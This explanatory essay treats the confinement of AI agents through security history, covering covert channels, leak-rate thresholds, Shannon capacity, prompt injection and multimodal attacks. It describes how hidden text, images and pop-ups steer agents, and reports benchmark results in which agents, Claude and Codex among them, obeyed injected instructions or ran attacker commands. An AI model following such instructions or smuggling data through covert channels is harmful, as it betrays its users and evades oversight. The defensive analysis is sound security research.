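# Can multimodal AI agents be confined against hidden instructions and covert leaks?

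## What does it mean to confine an AI agent?

In computer security, confining a program means letting it work on confidential data while making sure that it cannot pass the data to anyone unauthorised. The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed this problem in 1973, when many people ran their programs on the same large machine. The problem has returned with AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it open web pages, run code, click buttons and send messages. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A multimodal agent processes images, sound or screenshots as well as text. People give these agents access to their mail and files, and the same agents also read a great deal that strangers have written.

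Two things can go wrong. The agent may leak a secret, either openly or through a covert channel, which is a way of passing information that violates the system's security policy, usually through something not meant to carry messages. The agent may also follow an instruction in a stranger's text, which security researchers call prompt injection. The two often happen together, because the instruction is often to leak the secret, but either can happen alone. Security researchers described both dangers decades before anyone built a language model.

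### The customer, the service and the bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who uses a service, a program that processes the customer's data. The service's owner may keep its code secret, and the customer does not want the owner to see the data. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but they cannot keep the input from the service, because it needs the input to do the work.

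A service can also cheat its customer by doing the work badly, but the customer then has the wrong answers as evidence for claiming compensation. A leak generally leaves no sign, so Lampson wanted a safeguard that would hold for any program. It would guarantee only that a confined program cannot leak, and he accepted that a program that works well unconfined might fail under confinement.

The service's owner needs a copy of the bill to collect payment, so a dishonest service can leak information about the customer's data through the amount it charges. Lampson thought strict rules about the form of bills would limit the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it is harder because the arrangement requires a bill.

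Lampson listed several other leaks and sorted them into three classes. Storage channels are anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious example is the lock that stops two programs from reading and writing a file at the same time, because one program can set the lock and another can test for it. Legitimate channels are the messages that the service is supposed to send, such as the bill. Covert channels are things that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. A service can vary how hard it works the processor, and a program running beside it can notice the change in its own speed.

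Later usage of "covert channel" is broader. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, follows the Defense Department's definition, which covers any channel that moves information in violation of the security policy, including storage channels. In a timing channel, by contrast, one program varies its use of a shared resource and another measures how long its own work takes. Gligor adds that there is no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the sender and receiver synchronize using a clock instead of a stored value.

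To prevent leaks, Lampson first required that a confined program have no memory, since otherwise it could save the data from one call and hand them over the next time its owner ran it. Given that, the simplest sufficient rule is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. But opening a file requires a call to the operating system, so hardly any useful program could follow this rule. He replaced it with transitivity, which requires anything a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot run under confinement, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers have to find and close every storage channel it provides.

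Lampson set two requirements for the other channels. Masking means that the caller, not the service, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer computes her own bill, as buyers do in industrial purchasing, where the vendor publishes rates and may refuse the order. Enforcement means that the operating system makes the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can use a lot of computing resources. A customer who tolerates some leakage can use fewer by limiting how much the covert channels carry.

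Lampson offered this as a plausibility argument. He treated his examples as a sufficient list of channels "for the present" but conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. That concession still matters because masking and enforcement work only on channels that somebody has thought of.

### An agent in the service's place

Suppose an agent reads its user's mail, opens web pages, looks at screenshots and sends replies. The user is the customer and the agent is the service. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules on agents, treats the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one unit, which can affect the outside world only through a small, fixed set of channels for files, network and control. The replies and web requests correspond to the bill, because the agent is useless without them.

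The owner's role is harder to match to someone in the case of an AI agent. In Lampson's scenario, the program's owner hopes to receive the secret, so any dishonesty was in the code from the start. The company that supplies an agent could fill that role, but more often the worry is about somebody who wrote one of the emails or web pages the agent reads and has never touched its code.

Lampson's rules do not fit AI agents well. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, which his rules forbid. Most send everything they read to a model on another company's servers, and his transitivity rule requires the customer to either confine those servers or trust them. *Kairos* trusts them, treating the link to the model provider as internal and assuming that the provider does not collude with an attacker. That assumption is unnecessary if the model runs inside the boundary.

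Masking is the main difficulty. A customer can compute a bill from published rates, but there is no comparable way to compute the right reply to an email, and a user who could dictate every word of it would not need the agent. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) analyzes a similar version of Lampson's example, in which the billing routine sits inside a complicated proprietary program and the customer can check only that the bill looks roughly plausible. She then loses masking, and her only remaining guarantee is a bound on the total leak, equal to the capacity of the channel from service to owner multiplied by the number of messages that pass through it.

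Confinement also has a more basic requirement, which is a rule that neither the agent nor anything it reads can waive. Agents often fail this requirement. Gligor points out that looking for covert channels makes no sense where users set the access rules at their own discretion and every program inherits the user's rights. The operating system then cannot tell whether a program that releases a file is doing what its user wants, so a malicious program can release the file openly and doesn't need a covert channel. An agent that logs in as its user, with all the user's permissions, is in the same position.

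### Instructions coming in

In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which reported examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task and write something else, which the model followed. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

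Indirect prompt injection is the important form for agents. The attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it. For an agent, a prompt injection is any text, image or sound that the agent obeys as an instruction, even though it appears in material the agent was only meant to read. It is a hidden instruction if a person looking at the same material would not notice it, as with the CV.

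Pictures are no safer than text. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for multimodal agents, notes that an agent operating a computer infers the machine's state from screenshots. A planted image can therefore change what the agent does next, as well as what it writes.

David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers could fix SQL injection by enforcing that separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce. It receives a single stream of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness inside the model, and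 he advises builders to limit what a fooled model can do.

Gligor's 1993 guide already describes the inward danger. It notes that covert channels matter as much for integrity, meaning protection against untrustworthy input, as for secrecy, and gives the example of an accounts-payable program. A trusted user starts the program, which prints payees' names on signed cheque paper. The user's input is trustworthy, and the program and printer both run at the same high level of integrity. However, like most application code, the program's code comes from outside the trusted part of the system. It could contain a Trojan horse, a hidden malicious part, that sends a message to a process run by a less trusted user. The rules permit this because information may flow from high integrity to low. But the message opens a covert channel in the other direction, through which the less trusted user can feed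 the program illicit input and make the company print cheques "for questionable reasons".

Gligor considers it impractical to remedy this by verifying every application that might hold a Trojan horse and bringing it inside the trusted core.

The attacker in this story gets paid without any secret leaving the building. An attacker needs less today than in 1993. The accounts program had to contain a Trojan horse that checked for instructions, and those instructions had to arrive through a channel that the rules forbade. A language model takes instructions from text without a Trojan horse, and users often ask it to read text written by strangers.

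### Three conditions for theft, and the price of removing one

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together create the danger of data theft: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction telling the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Users can create all three conditions without noticing. A mail tool holds private data and delivers text from strangers, and any tool that can load an image from a web address can also send information to whoever runs that address.

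*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which proposes a checkpoint between agents and their tools, still uses these conditions. It adds that an agent that meets all three can cause harm while simply following its task, even without an attack.

Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns that into a design rule and illustrates the trade-offs with an imaginary Email-Bot that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies.

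Removing untrusted content means that the bot reads only mail from senders the user trusts, such as close friends. It then can't summarise mail from anyone else, which was the first task Meta wanted it for. Removing private data means running the bot in something like a test environment, but an inbox assistant is of little use without the inbox. A web research assistant loses less, and Meta suggests giving it a browser that is not logged in to anything. Removing communication means that the bot writes only to trusted recipients, or that a person approves each draft. This keeps most of the bot's function but requires human attention, and Meta concedes that people may click through warnings without reading them. Coding agents can hardly go offline either. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining the code they run, notes that they have good reason to contact model providers, software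 registries and documentation servers.

An agent may not have to give up the same capabilities for the whole task. In one of Meta's examples, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then makes a one-way switch to working on those systems with outside communication turned off.

Meta's third condition is wider than Willison's. It covers changing the state of a system as well as communicating, so it includes the cheque printer. But Meta's rule allows any two conditions together, and in a remark added to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even where there is no private data. The accounts-payable case shows he is right. The three conditions describe theft, so they can't be used to test whether an agent is safe from outside control.

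They also deal only with the open routes. A person who approves the bot's drafts has the same problem as Schroeder de Witt's customer, who can see that the bill looks plausible but not whether its exact wording or amount was chosen to pass information to someone.

### Counting what gets through

To say how much a bill or a reply could carry, one needs a unit. Claude Shannon supplied the theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. If a bill could equally well have come to any of eight amounts, reading it gives three bits, because 2³ = 8. Where the possibilities are not equally likely, their entropy gives the average uncertainty in bits:

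H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.081 bits, because you can nearly always predict the result.

Suppose that a sender transmits 1,000 yes/no signals a second, "yes" and "no" equally often, and that the receiver misreads one in a hundred at random. The receiver gets less than 990 bits of information a second, even though it reads about 990 signals correctly. Shannon showed why by considering a channel so noisy that what arrives has nothing to do with what was sent. Half the signals would still come out right by luck, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin, so counting correct signals would give a rate of 500 bits a second when no information arrives.

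That is a mistake because the receiver can't tell which signals are wrong. When the receiver reads a "yes", there is a 99% chance that the sender sent "yes", which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per signal, or 81 bits a second. The channel therefore delivers 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. With pure noise, the remaining uncertainty is a full bit per signal, so the channel delivers nothing.

The quantity in this calculation now goes by the name of mutual information. Write X for what the sender puts in and Y for what the receiver sees. Then

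I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when seeing Y tells you nothing about X. For a secret X and an outsider's view Y, that is what a perfect absence of leakage would look like.

How much a channel delivers depends on how the sender uses it. Its capacity is the mutual information under the best possible use:

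C = max I(X;Y), taken over all ways of choosing the input

In the example, the capacity is 0.919 bits per signal, because sending "yes" and "no" equally often is already the best choice. Shannon proved that suitable coding lets a sender transmit at any rate below capacity with errors as rare as desired, and that no coding can do this above capacity.

For anyone trying to confine a program, the theorem means that noise slows a leak but does not stop it. Lampson had already seen that a service can signal reliably through machine load as long as it has some effect on performance, however slight. The theorem also means that the channel's capacity limits every code the sender might invent, so an overseer who knows the capacity does not need to guess the code. The overseer does need to have found the channel and described it correctly.

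### No channel, a detected channel or a slow one

Confining an agent can mean eliminating a known channel, auditing its use or limiting its bandwidth. Gligor's guide treats these as separate ways of handling the channel. A defence that achieves one may do nothing for the others.

Elimination is the strictest approach. Designers can stop programs from sharing a resource or give each security level a fixed portion of it. Some memory then sits idle, and shared hardware such as the bus between processor and memory cannot be divided by user. The mathematical ideal behind elimination is noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs changes nothing an outside observer can see.

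Detection means leaving the channel in place and trying to catch anyone who uses it. Gligor asks that users be unable to evade the audit and that innocent activity not set it off. These requirements are hard to satisfy together because the same system operations serve both honest and covert purposes. Some timing channels in shared hardware are impractical to audit. Even a successful audit generally cannot show what leaked, since the sender may have encrypted it first.

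Slowing a channel means adding delay or noise until its residual capacity, the capacity left after the defence, is acceptably low. In Gligor's example, an operating system numbers new processes consecutively, so one program can tell whether another has just started a process. Numbering them at random can make that channel negligible with almost no overhead. In the 1980s, US evaluators even put figures on how fast a tolerable channel could be. But limiting the number of bits leaked limits the harm only if the secret is large or the sender is careless about what to send. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents at both ends could use a single remaining bit to convey the most damaging fact in the file.

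For incoming instructions, elimination would mean an agent whose actions cannot depend on what strangers write, and detection would mean a filter that recognises the instruction before the agent reads it. Slowing the instructions down helps very little, because a single false payee sent to the accounts-payable program is enough to do harm.

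## How much leakage did evaluated secure systems tolerate?

The US government treated leakage of about one bit per second as acceptable, though it didn't strictly enforce that figure or derive it from any particular threat. The figure comes from the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), or Orange Book, which set out what an operating system had to do to earn a security rating. The National Computer Security Center, then called the Computer Security Center, issued the first version in August 1983, and the Department adopted it with a few changes in December 1985. The Center is separate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also abbreviated NCSC, which published David C's post on prompt injection.

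### Why the search began at class B2

The ratings ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) point out that class C systems had no covert channels because they always ran at a single level of secrecy. Class B systems were multilevel, so they could hold both secret and top-secret data for users with different clearances, and they enforced labels that no user could waive. Class B1 required the labels but did not restrict covert channels, and Proctor and Neumann expected B1 systems to have plenty of them. From B2 upward, developers had to show that they had looked for ways around the labels.

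In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the computer scientist Jonathan Millen recalls learning early on why labels need this extra check. He had just proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal rule that keeps information from flowing to a lower level of secrecy. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but such access rules govern files and other labelled objects, and a program can also learn things from other sources, such as an error message.

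At B2 the developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels, determine the maximum rate of each and enable the system to audit their use. B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1 required formal methods.

### The three rates

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the eighth chapter of the criteria, starts from a trade-off, since slowing a channel below a certain rate often slows the machine for honest users too. Developers therefore needed to know roughly which rates were too high.

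The chapter classifies any rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could print. Millen says the writers had the ASR-33 teletype in mind. Rates below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because every multilevel system has some slow channels built deep into its design and removing them could cost a great deal. Wherever possible, a system should be able to audit any channel that may exceed the lowest threshold, 1 bit in 10 seconds, because auditing does not hurt performance and gives administrators a chance to notice a serious leak.

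Gligor turned this into a procedure. Developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, limit the remaining ones to 1 bit per second where they can, audit everything above 0.1, and ignore slower ones. He also noted that the criteria required only the ability to audit, so an administrator could leave auditing off, and a system with channels faster than 1 bit per second could still pass. Proctor and Neumann describe 1 bit per second as a firm ceiling for storage channels at B2, but Millen remembers that "there were never any requirements, just guidelines", and Gligor's reading of the criteria supports Millen.

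How serious these rates are depends on the size of the secret. The table shows how long a channel running steadily at each threshold would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key or a megabyte (8 million bits) of data.

| Rate | 256-bit key | One megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | about 2.5 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 93 days |
| 100 bits per second | under 3 seconds | 22 hours |

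A channel slow enough to be ignored under the criteria can therefore leak a key in under an hour, while one a thousand times faster needs most of a day to leak a modest file. Gligor's guide describes two similar cases. One system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, would leak about 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very probably catch anyone who ran it for that long. Gligor considered the threat negligible. The other system generates 64-bit keys that stay valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, perhaps before anyone read the audit log. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system.

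He concluded that nobody can set the limits while designing or evaluating an operating system, because the limits depend on what the customer will keep on it. The only basis he gave for the stated thresholds was a judgement that tighter ones would slow the system too much, plus the comparison with old terminals.

### Finding the channels

Applying a limit requires finding the channels first. Gligor represents each channel as a variable inside the system's trusted core, together with the operations that let one program change the variable and those that let another program get information about it. Finding the channels means looking for every such combination.

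Information-flow analysis looks for covert channels by reading a specification or program statement by statement. The statement "a := b" moves information from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b, else w := c" also moves information from v to w without copying v, because anyone who sees w may be able to work out whether v equalled k. The analyst assigns a secrecy level to each variable and tries to prove that no information flows from a higher level to a lower one. Wherever the proof fails, there may be a channel.

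Flow analysis often flags flows that leak nothing. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, 68 flows could not be proved secure, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. One tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms. This happens partly because the core's internal variables have no fixed security level: they may hold secret data at one moment and public data at the next.

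The shared resource matrix, which Richard Kemmerer proposed in 1983, does not require security levels at the start. The analyst draws a table with a row for each operation that programs can request and a column for each attribute of a shared resource, then marks whether each operation reads or modifies each attribute. The analyst also adds indirect reads. For instance, if an operation reads x and the system has set x according to y, the operation indirectly reads y. A column with both a reader and a modifier is a potential covert channel unless the sender and receiver already have a legal channel, nothing useful can pass between them, or they are the same program.

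This method works even on a manual written in plain English, but it can miss operations that the manual leaves out. Gligor compared a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of Secure Xenix's source code. The manuals had missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

Noninterference analysis tries to prove that there is nothing to find. Let w be a sequence of inputs from all users, ending with one from user Y, and let w/X be the same sequence with every input from user X deleted. X does not interfere with Y if

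Y(w) = Y(w/X)

for every such sequence, where Y(w) is the output that Y then receives. Gligor thought the method suited small, isolated trusted processes better than a kernel full of shared variables, where interference is to be expected. It also needs a formal specification or source code, and there were no automated tools for large systems.

With any of these methods, someone still has to check whether a program could use each potential channel, because the conditions for a flow may never arise when the system runs. One careful manual analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

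### Estimating the rate

Shannon's theory gives the capacity of a channel once the channel has been described. In 1987, Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* showed how to treat a whole computer as a channel from user X to user Y. Each trial ends when Y sees an output, and the channel's input for that trial is everything X has done since Y's previous output. Inputs from other users act as noise. Millen proved that if X does not interfere with Y, and X acts independently of the other users, the mutual information between X's inputs and Y's outputs is zero.

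The reverse does not hold, as he showed with a tiny machine that has two states, 0 and 1. Any input from any user flips the state, and Y can see the state. Suppose that the inputs from everyone except X are even in number with probability q. The capacity from X to Y is then

C = 1 − H(q) bits per trial

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If Y knows what everyone else did, there is no uncertainty and X can send a full bit. If the others' total is even nine times in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits. If odd and even are equally likely, it is zero, although X plainly affects what Y sees.

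So the same machine can have any capacity from zero to one bit per trial, depending on what an evaluator assumes about bystanders. An evaluator who requires noninterference in effect assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows or controls what the bystanders do. Gligor's guide similarly requires evaluators to assume that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves and lose no time synchronizing. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by as much as 75%, but they may not be running when the leak happens.

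With noise out of the way, what remains is to count messages. If N(t) is the number of different messages that take time t to send, the capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, include a simple case in which a low-level program's job takes time δ if a high-level program stays idle and 2δ if it does not. Every message starts with a short signal or a long one, so

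N(t) = N(t − δ) + N(t − 2δ)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor approaching 1.618 at each step. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits per δ. Reaching it requires using the short signal more often than the long one. A sender who used the two equally often would need 1.5δ per bit on average and achieve only 0.667 bits per δ.

A 4% difference hardly matters. In Secure Xenix, when the two signals took about the same time, the full calculation never differed by more than 20% from a simpler formula that assumes both signals are used equally often. But a common defence is to delay only one signal, usually an error message that legitimate programs rarely receive. The simpler formula can then give a figure that is much too low, because a clever sender avoids the slow signal.

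Gligor estimated that one Secure Xenix channel, based on a shared table that could fill up, could leak about 47 bits per second, and that another, based on directories, could leak about half a bit per second. Under the criteria, developers should slow down the table channel if they can and make the directory channel auditable.

A sender who uses several channels in parallel gets roughly the sum of their rates, but the criteria neither required nor recommended that developers account for this. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second, each acceptable on its own, would together leak 18 bits per second. Gligor thought that evaluators should consider combinations anyway.

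### The price of closing a timing channel

In his 1975 reply to Lampson's note, Steven Lipner thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Closing timing channels, however, "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University course slides, 2007). Purdue University's lecture slides, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, summarise the remedy he considered. Each program would see only a virtual clock that advanced with its own activity, so it could not notice that another program had slowed it down. Lipner was unsure this could work, because users can sense time independently of the machine, and he suspected that timing channels might be impossible to close wherever programs share physical hardware.

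In the early 1990s Digital Equipment Corporation tried a milder version of the idea. Its VAX security kernel, designed for class A1, used what Hu called fuzzy time, which adds small random errors to every clock a program can read. Gligor put the performance loss at only 5 to 6%, which suggests that Lipner had been too pessimistic about it. But Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, modelled a clock that ticked every 20 milliseconds on average, as in the VAX kernel, and still predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. He proposed further countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler.

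Another approach from those years limits leaks through acknowledgements. A low-level system may send messages to a high-level one, but it needs confirmation that they arrived, and the high-level system can leak information by varying how long it takes to confirm. Kang and Moskowitz's *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* proposes placing a pump between the two. The pump stores each message, confirms receipt itself and passes the message to the high-level system. It delays its confirmations by random amounts based on a moving average of the high-level system's recent response times. The low-level system therefore waits about as long as before on average, but individual delays reveal much less.

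Adding noise usually hurts performance more than that. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database in which a low-level user's update succeeds only if every higher-level user accepts it. One of those higher-level users can leak information by choosing when to refuse. The system could add noise by making everyone refuse some updates at random. With 15 users in all, each refusing one update in ten, the paper's formulas imply that the channel's capacity would fall from 1 bit per update to about 0.15. An honest user would then need nearly five attempts on average to get an update accepted.

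To avoid relying on partial protection, Proctor and Neumann proposed giving each processor data of only one secrecy level and sharing nothing between levels except specially designed disks and network units. This might waste some capacity, but it would leave no covert channels. Nobody built such a system, and Millen suspected that sponsors preferred to keep believing it was impossible. More recently, Heiser argued that operating systems should isolate programs in time as they already do in memory, and found that existing ones could not prevent timing channels.

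### Small secrets

Proctor and Neumann also objected to the thresholds. They thought most security officers worried about whether data leaked at all, not only how quickly. A channel so noisy that it passes only a millionth of a bit per second can still leak the answer to a yes/no question in about twelve days. In another of their examples, a channel sends one signal about every 17 minutes and a quarter of the signals are wrong, but a spy who asks for the same answer repeatedly can be 99% sure of it after about five hours. They accepted slow channels only in unusual cases, such as battlefield data that stops being secret before anyone could finish leaking it.

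Moskowitz and Kang's objection goes deeper, because it applies even to a channel with no capacity at all. They imagined a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the next takes 2, then 4, then 8. After n bits the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick

which approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet four bits get through perfectly in 15 ticks. A 256-bit key would never get through, which makes the channel harmless for one secret and wide open for another. Their other example passes 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero as well.

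Capacity describes a channel's behavior over a very long time, but a short message can leak quickly. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The system's owner would specify what length of message matters, how quickly it would have to escape and how accurately it would have to arrive, and the designer would have to keep any leak within those limits. They gave no standard values. A later survey, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, draws a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and those that only a sustained leak would. It also rejects Shannon capacity as the general measure.

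The Common Criteria, the international standard that succeeded the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s, set no fixed rates. One requirement limits the capacity of illicit information flows, and whoever writes a product's security requirements chooses the maximum. Other requirements cover eliminating or monitoring such flows. The limit can now depend on the use, which is close to what Gligor had asked for. But it remains a limit on capacity, so the small-message objection still applies.

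### What changes for an agent

This procedure can also be applied to an AI agent, at least when the agent runs in a sandbox on one machine. Evaluators examined the trusted core of a secure system and assumed that any program outside it might contain a Trojan horse, so they never had to understand the applications. They can treat the agent as one more untrusted program. An evaluator can still list its operating-system calls and estimate the worst case for each channel without knowing anything about the model.

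That stops working if the model becomes part of the core, for example because a designer relies on it to decide whether an outgoing email reveals confidential information. Flow analysis and noninterference analysis need a specification or source code that shows which outputs depend on which inputs. A language model's code shows very little of this, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. To be safe, an analyst has to assume that every word of a reply may depend on every word the model has read, and flow analysis then flags everything.

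The list of shared resources fails sooner, once the agent goes online. A website the agent visits, a calendar it shares with other people and the model provider's servers are all resources that one party can affect and another can observe. They belong to different companies, which can change them without notice, and the evaluator usually has neither the source code nor a full specification. The Xenix manuals described a single system whose code was available for comparison, yet they still omitted half the operations on one variable.

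Attackers also have less to arrange than they did in Millen's day. A spy then needed a Trojan horse on the machine that could find sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a partner program running at a lower level, without either program setting off an alarm. Millen reports that Bob Morris confirmed at a workshop that someone malicious had gone to this trouble. With an agent, a prompt injection can take the place of the Trojan horse. Proctor and Neumann thought an installation could assume it had no Trojan horses only if experts had reviewed every program and the system had no compilers, command interpreters or other tools for creating new code. A coding agent is such a tool, so an installation that runs one can't make that assumption.

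The hardest mismatch concerns messages the agent is allowed to send. Gligor defines a channel as covert only if the policy forbids the two parties to communicate. Millen used a different term, information hiding, for smuggling data inside a permitted message. An analyst using the shared resource matrix can mark a column harmless if the same two programs already have a legal channel. An agent with an email account has a legal channel to everyone it may write to, but its user still wants some of the information it holds kept out of those emails.

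## What do images, sound and screens add, and what has happened in practice?

Images and sound make it easier to slip instructions into an agent and data out of it, because they contain far more detail than a person perceives. A full-HD screenshot has about two million pixels at 24 bits each, or about 50 million bits before compression, compared with about 24,000 bits for a page of plain text. Speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second, with 16 bits per sample, produces 256,000 bits a second, while the words spoken in that second would take about 120 bits as text. The Orange Book classed any covert channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth.

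A hidden message could use only part of that space, since a sender who wants to avoid notice can't change every pixel freely. But Lampson's limit of tens of bits for a bill would be much harder to enforce if the bill came with a photograph. Images can also be used to attack the model that receives them. An attacker who controls a picture can adjust a great many values and watch how the model responds, without writing any text that a person could read.

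Screens also let the agent take more kinds of action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that a browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these actions.

### A different page for the model

An agent and its user can open the same document and get different content. The agent's software may extract the text from a PDF instead of displaying the page, or read a web page's underlying structure, including parts that a browser never shows. Many systems also shrink large pictures before the model processes them, which can remove details that the user sees or bring out a pattern that the user missed.

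*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) tested whether AI assistants act on hidden text in a PDF. Howard prepared two versions of a school algebra quiz, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem. The two looked the same on the page, so a teacher who compared printouts would have approved both. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each had to prepare a worked answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem, even though both noted that it was not on the visible page. They did not comply with some of the other hidden requests, such as one involving a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each assistant once per version, so the test gives no failure rate.

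A similar test went better for the defender. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them invisible to a person. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two of the six. The other four reached the model mixed in with the collection days, including one to report that a £52 subscription was free. Saxton's agents gave the right price on all three routes tested, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none. Saxton still blocks risky actions with a program outside the model, because the next page will use different wording, which the agents might obey.

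One of Meta's suggestions for its hypothetical Email-Bot was to have a person approve each draft. The gap weakens this safeguard because the approver can check only what the screen displays. The original email may have contained an invisible instruction that shaped the draft, and data can leave in a part of the message that the mail program doesn't show.

Published attacks get instructions to an agent in several ways. The simplest is readable text in a pop-up, message or picture, which a person would notice if anyone were watching. Attackers can also put text where software reads it but people don't, as in the quiz. Adversarial images need no text, because the attacker has a computer adjust the pixels until a model responds in the chosen way. Researchers have applied the same idea to sound. Attackers can also encrypt an instruction and get the agent to decrypt it. Data can leak out through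 a web address that the agent or browser requests, the wording of an ordinary reply, or a picture or sound file with the data hidden inside.

### How often agents obey the screen

Visible wording is enough to steer many agents. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built working copies of five kinds of site and placed malicious instructions in them as pop-ups, chat messages or emails. A person would usually spot these, but the test assumes that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching. The benchmark has 306 cases, and the team ran each of eight agents three times on the cases suited to it. Six were browser agents, and the other two could also use the computer's files and command line.

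One model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, appeared in both groups. The table shows how often it completed the attacker's task.

| Copied site | As a computer-use agent | As a browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates on the left partly to a defensive layer in Anthropic's computer-use software, which the browser software lacked. That explanation fits the first three rows, where the instruction arrived in a pop-up, but not the last two, where it arrived as an ordinary message and the advantage vanished or reversed. The comparison is also rough, because the two agents faced different tasks and the Messenger row covers only 23 cases in total.

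The other five browser agents each completed the attacker's task in at least 30% of cases on every site. On the BBC copy, OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 96.5% of cases and its older GPT-4o in 49.1%. Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions made no consistent difference.

The user's own request mattered more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the injected task in 96.7% of email cases when the user asked it to reply to messages, and in 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to adopt an instruction that resembles its assigned work. Howard's result is consistent with this, since the assistants refused the odd requests but did the extra algebra.

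In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained image regions with no readable text to make an agent run a chosen command. They put these regions on web pages they controlled and sent agents to those pages on harmless tasks. They tested five publicly available models on 120 cases each. Across the 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's command in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%, and the attack had its intended effect on the machine, such as deleting a folder or copying a private key, in 20.3%.

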